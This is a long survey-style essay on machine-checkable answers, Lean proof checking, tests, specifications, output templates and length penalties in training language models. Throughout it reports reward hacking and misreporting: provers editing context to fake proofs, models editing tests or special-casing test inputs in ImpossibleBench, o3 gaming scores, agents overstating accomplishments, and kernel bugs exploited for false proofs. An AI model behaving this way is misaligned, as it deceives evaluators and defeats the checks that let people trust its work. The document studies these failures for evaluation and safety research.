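*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations go wrong, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced valid code for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted the translations of only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined every rejected translation that compiled and confirmed errors in 54, or 23.8% of all the statements. Feedback from Lean contributed to these errors, because the agent repaired statements until they compiled and some repairs changed the meaning. The feedback produced most of the increase in valid code, but nearly half of that increase consisted of translations that failed the faithfulness test.

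Newer models make far fewer translation mistakes. One judge accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 without tools. A later review of the 54 rejected translations from the two newer models classified only four as real errors, less than 1% of everything they attempted. That figure omits any errors the judge accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations. The test also used textbook statements, which are much shorter than the definitions behind a research theorem.

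A translation system's average error rate can be low even when its error rate on incorrect steps is much higher. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times higher. In twelve cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system silently fixed it because the code wouldn't compile otherwise, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Such fixes are especially harmful when an evaluator wants to know whether the prose is correct, because they remove the evidence that it was wrong.

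Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. This result applies to all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect translator but not one that makes very few errors on ordinary textbooks.

Even formal statements that researchers rely on contain mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems. Among about 10,300 problems, counting duplicates, they found 398 faults that software could certify. Half were improper axioms in a single set. Others came from Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which 2 − 3 (for natural numbers) and 2/0 are both 0. They corrected 20 unprovable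 problems, and one prover then solved three of them. A fault can also make a problem easier. They recount how an AI called Aristotle settled a problem of Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the weakness until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Provers that exploit the checker

The second term in the bound, k, covers faults in the software that accepts proofs. Training can find these faults without anyone looking for them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, were training a model to write Lean proofs when its success rate suddenly surged around the 80th training step. Their checker confirmed that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the material around the theorem. The model had learned to cheat by changing that material. The researchers added a stricter check,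 resumed training from step 80 and compared the two resulting models on 1,024 problems:

| | Model trained with the faulty checker | Model trained with the stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiled | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Passed the stricter check as well | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 71% of the proofs that the faulty checker accepted from the first model failed the stricter check. The cheating also displaced valid proofs, since the model trained with the stricter checker produced many more of them. About 29% of that model's apparently successful proofs still failed the stricter check, so fixing the reward reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

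Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe another case, in which a fault in older versions of Lean let a tactic report success without a complete proof. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

The kernel has had faults too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It would have let malicious code prove anything, but comparator was unaffected. A more serious one followed within days. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. The "disproof" relied on a kernel bug, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report.

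The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that this bug could get a false proof past comparator. The independent kernel nanoda didn't have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. Using several kernels therefore helps most against accidental errors. If two kernels each independently missed one invalid proof in a thousand, both would miss about one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to a prover that searches for weaknesses, because it can target both kernels in the same proof.

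These cases show that k is above zero, but faults in a checker are easier to repair than faults in human judgment. Once developers fix a kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with it and find the ones that relied on the fault. No comparable repair exists for people who have accepted a persuasive argument, and retraining evaluators doesn't correct the grades they have already given.

### Tests check only some cases

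Most programs come with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a program that counts a tenant's notice days needs to know whether February has 29 days, and a model writes this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a leap-year function returns true whenever the year is divisible by four. It passes three reasonable tests, returning false for 2023 and true for 2024 and 2000. But it also returns true for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years because century years must be divisible by 400.

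The error affects three years in every 400. A test on a random year would have a 0.75% chance of exposing it, so an evaluator would need 398 such tests for a 95% chance of catching it. Someone who knows the calendar could catch it with one test. A function that returns true only for 2000 and 2024 would also pass the original three tests, and rewarding a policy only for passing them would not favor the correct program. The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues also benefited from tests that missed their errors.

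*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models deliberately satisfy tests at the expense of the task. The researchers altered tests to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring a function that recognizes primes to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated. When the researchers changed one expected value in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on repairs to real software and 2.9% of programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test inputs and returned whatever the tests required.

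Instructions had very uneven effects. On another set of altered puzzles, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, the stricter prompt reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting models stop and ask for human help on those repairs reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives figures from a test in which the rate rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% after a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

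Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, partly because a model can hardly match an altered value that it cannot see. It also made models worse at the original tasks. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as on another set of tasks, though METR notes that the research tasks may also have been harder. On one of the research tasks, OpenAI's o3 eventually gamed the score in every run.

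Newer models still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when prompted not to cheat. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Cheating is less common in realistic long tasks, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found it in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more.

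A model that is honestly trying to do a task can also write a flawed program that passes its tests. Luca Compagna (2026) of the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks of fixing real security flaws. Its patches passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks and the security tests on 19.0%. So on at least 40.8% of the tasks, an evaluator who ran only the functional tests would have approved a patch that failed a security test.

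A developer could ask another model to look for cheating, but this again relies on a judge that reads and interprets a transcript. In ImpossibleBench, model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks.

### Proving a program correct

Verified programming replaces the list of tests with a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do on every input. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a developer can write the specification, prove the program correct and produce working code in the same system, as LambdaClass' *If It Compiles, It Is Correct* explains. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* notes that the compiler removes the proof, so it doesn't slow the program down.

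For the calendar function, a good specification would be:

For every year y, is_leap(y) is true exactly when y is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100.

No valid proof can show that the faulty function meets this specification, because 1900 is a counterexample. A correct function can come with a proof that covers every year, including those nobody would think to test.

The guarantee is only as strong as the specification. Suppose the model writes a weaker one, "whenever is_leap(y) is true, y is divisible by 4". The faulty function meets it, and so does a function that always returns false. A specification can also be empty, such as "is_leap(y) is either true or false", which any function that returns true or false satisfies. A model that chooses both the program and its specification can therefore produce a valid proof for useless code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial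 projects in which faulty specifications caused a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts. The engineers who verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had to revise its specifications extensively to match the behaviour they intended.

Trying a specification on programs known to be wrong can reveal some of these weaknesses. If a program that always returns false passes, the specification needs another condition. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered software tasks in a similar way. They ran the new tests against the original repair and an empty one, and discarded any task where either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed value.

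A specification also doesn't cover properties that its author left out. A proof that a login program admits everyone with the right password doesn't establish that it refuses everyone else, or that it responds in a reasonable time. Listing such requirements is easier than reading thousands of lines of code, but whoever lists them has to know what could go wrong.

### Which tasks can take this form

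Machine checking suits a task when someone can state, before seeing the answer, a condition that good answers meet and bad ones don't. Many useful tasks only partly meet this requirement.

| Task | What software can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a conjecture | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the right one, and whether the result matters |
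| Repair a program | The tests, or a proof against a specification | Whether these cover what users need |
| Decide whether a tenant may leave | Arithmetic on dates and notice periods | Whether the inputs reflect the whole lease |
| Advise the tenant whether to leave | Rent and moving costs | The tenant's circumstances and priorities |
| Choose a public policy | The calculations behind a forecast | The assumptions, and which outcomes matter most |
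| Choose a research project | Very little before the work begins | Whether the question is worth years of effort |

The lease example shows what goes wrong when someone formalizes too little. If a person enters sixty days as the required notice and forty-five as the notice given, software can determine without error that the notice is too short. But if the misleading policy enters the data, it can record that clause 9 requires "written notice" and omit the number of days. The program will then wrongly approve the tenant's departure, even though its logic is valid. Even a careful formalization might leave out clause 31, and a program that returns only "permitted" or "not permitted" can't include the suggestion that the landlord could waive the rest of the notice.

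Requiring checkable calculations for policy judgments risks favoring whatever is easiest to compute. A city deciding whether to build a tram line can require a model to submit a checkable calculation of costs and passenger numbers. Noise, fairness between districts and the look of a historic street will be left out unless someone assigns them numbers, and those numbers may decide the result. Every line of the calculation could then be correct even though the recommendation depends on a weight that nobody has examined. Free-form advice can also hide such a choice, but it leaves room to explain the choice and invite the reader to disagree.

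Research taste is harder still to check. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not whether it opens up a field or merely fills a gap. Waiting to see which projects succeed provides some evidence, but it arrives years later and reveals little about the projects nobody tried. METR's 2026 report found that agents' judgment was considerably weaker on tasks where they couldn't improve a score step by step. The agents made critical errors, justified doing easier versions of the task and overstated what they had accomplished. A developer who accepts only checkable answers to questions of research taste also risks settling for an easier version of the question, because that is often the only version software can check.

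## What templates and short answers cost in accuracy and usefulness

Few answers can be written as a proof, but a developer can force almost any answer into a template or a word limit, which may make it worse as well as less persuasive. Most research on how these restrictions make answers worse comes from software engineering, because programs need answers in a fixed layout such as JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. This research did not involve human evaluators, so it measures how much a restriction reduces helpfulness but not how it affects exploitability.

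### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A request for a format in the prompt changes those probabilities but leaves every token possible. Constrained decoding blocks, or masks, each token that would break the format, and rescales the rest:

p_C(token) = p(token) / Z if the format allows the token, and 0 if it doesn't,

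where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a template for the lease question allows only "Yes" or "No", and the model is about to write its first token.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Yes" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "It" | 0.5 | 0 |

Z is 0.5, so the mask doubles the probability of both remaining tokens, including the wrong one. Whether the mask helps depends on what would have followed "It". If the model would only have written "It depends", the mask raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60%. But "It" might have begun a comparison of the sixty days required with the forty-five given. If such comparisons led to the right answer 90% of the time, the unmasked model would be right 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75% of the time, and the mask would lower this to 60%. Much of the disagreement about formats is about whether a restriction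 removes clutter or reasoning.

### The format tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting answers in a fixed format: using JSON mode (a setting that guarantees valid JSON), asking for the format in the prompt, and letting the model answer in prose before converting the answer. Models generally did worse on reasoning tasks under the stricter methods. GPT-3.5 solved 76% of grade-school maths problems in plain text, 75% when told to reply in JSON and 49% when also told which fields to use. On another task, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered before it had reasoned. Strict formats did less harm, and sometimes helped, when the task was to pick a label, such as one of 49 diagnoses.

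*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) examines why requiring a format lowers performance. It defines the format tax as performance with free-form output minus performance under the required format. Ten models attempted competition maths problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and some also did open-ended writing tasks. The required formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

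Six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Testing these six on the three reasoning tasks in four formats, each with and without a mask, gives 144 comparisons with free-form output. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in four, about as many gains as chance alone would produce.

Most of the loss came from asking for a format, which lowered the open-weight models' scores by about four points on average. Adding the mask lowered them by roughly another 1.6. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when they only asked for the format. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the models' reasoning did not improve.

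Newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano averaged one to three points higher with a requested format than without one. Enforcing a format with a decoder mask could still cause large losses. When the decoder forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

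The writing tasks are closer to what many users want from a model. Asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of five models by 5 to 16 points. The scores came from a model judge and hardly changed when the researchers removed the markup, so the text itself had become worse.

A template may reduce accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form answers to the same question 71% of the time. Correct free-form answers became wrong least often when the formatted answer was about the same length, and more than 40% of the time when the length changed the most in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that templates and word limits reduce accuracy partly for the same reason.

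### Rival explanations

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format harms performance only when the task already uses most of a model's capacity. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% accuracy when given a detailed JSON template, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% when an equally detailed prompt let it answer in prose, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

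GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply as the template grew. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, it scored 58.3%, almost the same as in free-form. A slightly longer template that split the reasoning into structured steps lowered this to 47.1%, and the full 1,774-character template, which also asked for known values, an approach and verification, lowered it to 36.3%. A template with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17%, because the model no longer wrote out any reasoning.

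Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Haiku's collapse was mostly due to the test's 2,048-token limit. The template used so many tokens that 49% of answers were cut off, and Haiku recovered to 84% when the limit was raised to 8,192. The claim that Sonnet can handle a heavy template is also doubtful. When Fan reran that condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service, but Sonnet's other conditions stayed stable. Fan also suggests that top models seem immune only because the tests are too easy. Claude Opus 4.7 did drop from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths with JSON, but this could be chance (p = 0.09).

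In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Using a mask that allowed only an answer field, instead of just requesting JSON, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a calendar task, both methods always produced valid entries, but the share of correct entries was 91.5% with the request and 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

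The fourth account defends the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning all stay the same and the format allows the right answer. The proof follows from the formula. Each token of the right answer survives the mask, and dividing by a Z of at most 1 can only make it more likely:

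P_C(right answer) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …) ≥ P(right answer).

Their experiments on open models had similar results, with the largest gains when the mask also enforced the form of a valid answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It correctly listed o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". A mask that required exactly four letters produced "oyaa". Rules of this kind raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 53.6% to 71.0%.

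| Study | What the researchers compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Free-form output with a requested format, then with a mask added | About −4 points, then about −1.6 more |
| Fan | Free reasoning with a requested heavy template, no mask | −0.6 (Sonnet) to −36.2 (Haiku) |
| Ray | Requested JSON with masked JSON | −8.7 overall, −43.5 on the calendar task |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same request without and with a mask | Gains, up to 17.4 points from rules about valid answers |

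The four papers' findings are more alike than their titles suggest. In all four, models usually did better when they reasoned freely before filling in the format, so the main danger is a format that displaces reasoning. Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. both conclude that prompts and formats cause most of the loss and masks cause little or none.

Much of the apparent conflict between Nguyen and colleagues and Ray comes from how they score answers. Ray's figure of 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON. If we count only answers that software could use, almost the whole loss disappears, with accuracy falling from 12.0% to 11.0%. Nguyen and colleagues count unusable answers as wrong, including valid JSON that the model had wrapped in a code block. That makes sense when software reads the answers, but a human evaluator can read broken JSON, so Ray's more lenient count is the better guide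 to how much a mask would reduce accuracy for people.

The calendar result is harder to explain, because every entry was valid under both methods. The prompt that Ray prints doesn't name the fields the mask required, and that mismatch could seriously hurt the results. But the unmasked model also filled in every field, which would be surprising if its instructions hadn't listed them.

One later result contradicts the view that asking for a format causes most of the loss in accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking three open models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing JSON lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't refute the proof, because the proof assumes that the reasoning stays fixed, and a mask applied to the reasoning can change it. But developers have to measure the loss on each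 model they use and retest its safety behaviour, which may also change with the format.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the task. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested small models on tasks that need little reasoning, such as copying the details of a receipt into fields. Masking raised the content accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 77% to 99%. Looking up the notice period in clause 9 is a similar task, but deciding whether anything else in the lease overrides it takes more reasoning.

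A mask can also make errors harder for evaluators to notice, because they can tell from a broken answer that something has gone wrong. In Ray's main experiment, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% with the mask. Chavan describes an extreme case in which a masked model filled in every field of an email and scored full marks, although the body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." An evaluator who checked only that every field was filled in would approve that email.

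### What short answers leave out

Asking a model to be brief does not reliably limit the length of its output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens of reasoning when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same brevity instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. A hard token cap does enforce a limit, but it can cut an answer off before the conclusion, as it did with Haiku.

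When models do comply, they leave things out. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) took 100 ordinary requests, added a reminder to be concise and precise, and ran each one four times. A model judged whether each response answered the request fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the results for five of the nine models, with and without the reminder.

| Model | Average tokens | Full answers | Partial answers |
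|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% | 4.2% → 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% | 9.5% → 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% | 6.5% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% | 13.8% → 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% | 19.3% → 64.0% |

Answers became incomplete much more often than they became useless. Of the nine models, only GPT-5 lost nothing, but it also shortened its answers the least. The figures may exaggerate the loss, since model judges tend to favour longer answers. Feiglin and colleagues report high agreement between the model judges and people who checked 100 of the judgments.

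Short answers can also be less truthful. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions based partly on satire and other false stories, with either a neutral instruction or one to be brief. The instruction to be brief made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A truthful answer has to explain that no such plan exists, which takes more words than naming a country, the shortest reply that seems to answer the question.

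A tight limit therefore tends to reduce accuracy and usefulness most when the question itself is misleading, as does a list of options that omits "the question is mistaken". In the lease example, a tenant might ask which clause allows departure on 31 March. If no clause does, a template with only a field for a clause number has no place for the correct answer.

Caveats and expressions of uncertainty may also be lost, though neither experiment counted them separately. An answer that omits the landlord's power to waive the notice period would probably count as partial in the first experiment. Uncertainty is easier to keep than caveats because it can be expressed in very few words. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence even in answers of about nine words. A template could require a statement of confidence without making answers much longer, provided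 the developer can make that statement honest.

Shorter answers contain fewer errors, mainly because they contain fewer claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared one-sentence, neutral and detailed answers to 50 questions. The short answers looked more faithful to their sources only because they gave the judge less to check. The detailed answers contained more supported claims relative to how much they said.

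Training can make a model more selective about what it cuts than a blunt limit can. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with a reward based on whether retrieved documents supported its output. The model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything it dropped was wrong or unsupported. A limit on claims is meant to have the same effect, but a reward for shortness alone would not teach the model which claims to drop.

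Average length is also a poor guide to how much a restriction has reduced accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) reports on a small model trained to answer medical questions briefly, with three strengths of length penalty. All three shortened the average answer by 73–75%. Accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 40.8% without a penalty and 44.0% with the mildest one, a gain small enough to be chance. It was 31.9% with the middle penalty and 4.6% with the strongest, which left most responses only one or two tokens long.

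### Reasoning first, restricted answer second

The main remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final answer. The model can write a free-form answer that a second step converts into the restricted form, or it can reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the visible answer. Kim and Lee used the same idea to avoid most of the legibility tax.

Conversion works well on questions with definite answers. Compared with answering in the required format straight away, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations that Lee and colleagues tested and worsened it in two. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. In Fan's experiments, putting the reasoning first recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Conversion roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues added fewer than 15 by letting the model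 reason freely and applying the mask only to the final answer.

A template can also include space for reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used a complicated template for logic questions, with a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part. With recent models, accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. When Fan instead forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a software command, with no space to reason first, its accuracy on hard maths fell from 60% to 10%.

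These recoveries are mostly on questions whose answer is a number, a letter or a name, so conversion loses nothing that affects the benchmark score. But converting advice to yes or no, even accurately, would omit the landlord's option to waive the remaining notice. On the writing tasks, conversion to LaTeX recovered only part of the lost quality for most models.

Letting the model reason freely before it gives a restricted answer creates problems whether or not the evaluator sees the reasoning. If the reasoning is hidden, the answer is probably more accurate than it would have been without it, but no easier to check, and the evaluator misses the self-contradictions and weak arguments that sometimes expose a wrong answer. If the reasoning is visible, the model can use that unrestricted text to persuade the evaluator, despite the limit on the final answer. It can do the same with a free-text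 field inside a template.

A developer could give the evaluator only the restricted answer and have someone else inspect the reasoning. That second person would see all the persuasive material, but could have more time, access to the sources and no power to approve the answer. The developer could also show the restricted answer with a quotation that software has matched to the source document, such as a lease, although the model could still quote selectively.

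## Enforcing a restriction without creating a new target

A restriction limits what a policy can show evaluators, but training still favours the remaining outputs that win the most approval. A policy that can no longer gain approval by writing long answers may learn to write confident ones instead. This is bias substitution, in which optimization shifts from a grading flaw that the restriction blocks to one that it doesn't. The extent of the shift depends partly on how the developer enforces the restriction.

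### What each method leaves open

The policy can't break a hard limit, such as a decoder mask or truncation at a set length, but it controls everything the limit doesn't restrict. Under a fifty-word cap, that includes which words it uses and how confident they sound. The policy can also affect what truncation removes by putting its claims first and its caveats last, so that only the caveats are cut.

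A penalty lets the policy break the rule when doing so raises its total reward. If the penalty subtracts one point for every extra hundred words, the policy still gains by adding a hundred words that raise predicted approval by two points. The penalty therefore removes unpersuasive padding but keeps the most persuasive extra text.

A learned detector is a model trained to recognize something that simple software can't count, such as rhetoric or deception. The developer can use its output as a penalty, a filter, or a guide for the people who label training data. A detector covers far more than a word list, but the policy can still use any rhetoric or lie that the detector misses.

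### A worked example with three traits

Suppose a policy's reward rises by 3 for each unit of length that training adds to its answers, by 2 for each unit of flattery and by 1 for each unit of quality. Training can move the policy only a limited distance from its starting point, so the squares of the three changes can sum to at most 1. The policy with the highest reward changes each trait in proportion to its reward per unit, so the changes are (3, 2, 1) divided by √14 (about 3.74).

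| | Length | Flattery | Quality | Reward from flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 3.47 |
| Length barred | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| Length and flattery barred | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Barring length nearly halves the reward that the policy gets from flaws, but it also raises both flattery and quality by two thirds. Whether users gain depends on how much each flaw hurts them. Suppose a unit of quality adds 1 to a user's total benefit and a unit of flattery subtracts 1. If length is harmless, barring it lowers the total from −0.27 to −0.45. If a unit of length also subtracts 1, barring it raises the total from −1.07 to −0.45.

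The shift depends on the assumption that the three traits share a budget. Length used 0.64 of the permitted total of 1, and barring it frees that amount for the other two. If each change instead carries its own penalty, say half its square, the best changes are 3 for length, 2 for flattery and 1 for quality. Barring length then leaves flattery and quality unchanged.

Real training can resemble either case. The formula for the ideal policy given earlier uses a fixed β, which sets a constant penalty rate for moving away from the starting policy. But in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) adjusted the penalty rate throughout training to hold the policy at a set distance from its starting point, which is in effect a limit on that distance.

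Substitution can happen even when the penalty rate for moving away from the starting model is fixed, if the traits are correlated in that model's answers. Suppose shorter answers tend to flatter more, with a correlation of −0.3 between length and flattery, and both traits follow a normal distribution. Rewarding length then holds flattery down to 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.1, and removing that reward raises flattery to 2. With a correlation of +0.3, removing the length reward would lower flattery from 2.9 to 2.

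Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a link of the first kind in 14,375 answers from eight models. The questions came from people describing a conflict in which other Reddit users had judged them at fault. Answers that took the person's side anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked separately for a one-word verdict, siding with the person had no reliable link to length.

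### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

The same May 2026 paper contains the most direct test of bias substitution in language-model training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

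| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Open trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. The policy also became more confident, its confidence became a less reliable indicator of correctness, and it answered far fewer trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the penalty had no side effects. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

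Flattery, the trait that rises in the worked example, did not change significantly here, even though Lamparth and colleagues had linked it to short answers. The model could recover lost reward more easily by sounding confident than by flattering. A length penalty directly discourages hedges because they add words, and reward models also tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

Substitution may not explain the whole result. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while trivia accuracy fell by fifteen. A model pressed to be brief may lose accuracy because it works out less before answering, as many models did under strict templates. Cutting answers to the same length with a mask, without changing the reward, would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen in ordinary training, but not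 how often.

### Why testing the reward model isn't enough

Developers usually test a correction by applying the corrected reward model to a fixed set of answers. The correction passes if the model no longer gives longer answers higher scores and still ranks good answers above bad ones. But training then produces new answers, on which the correction may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results by what happens to the trained policy.

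| | Other flaws stay the same | Another flaw changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Harmless substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof produces all four outcomes by changing only the starting policy, while the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same. The calculation with correlations helps explain why, since the same correction raised flattery in a model whose short answers were more flattering and lowered it in a model whose long answers were.

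According to a second theorem, a developer can identify the effect of a correction by training one policy with it and one without it, then comparing the two on quality and every other flaw of interest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, using two or more starting models. Choosing the best of several sampled answers can substitute for full training. The comparison can rule out a shift only to flaws the developer has listed, and comparing averages could miss a flaw that increases in some answers and decreases in others.

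A review of 30 published methods for correcting reward models found none with enough reported evidence to show that it worked without side effects. Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved a policy's answers, but their evaluations didn't test for other flaws and so could have missed side effects.

One of the five methods fits a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general requests. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while training compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the link between length and score was stronger than before. On grade-school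 maths problems, all five scored longer answers higher. With one of them, picking the highest-scoring of several maths answers became 3.6 points less accurate after the correction.

### Corrections that create the opposite bias

The reward models that developers download already show some overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. The right solution was either a concise version, averaging 171 words, or an expanded version of about 477 words. The wrong one averaged 184 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should choose the right solution equally often with either version.

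None of the five did. The oldest did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but it usually picked the right one when it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, were more likely to reject a right answer when it was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead. A policy trained on such a model's judgments would learn to leave out working that an evaluator needs.

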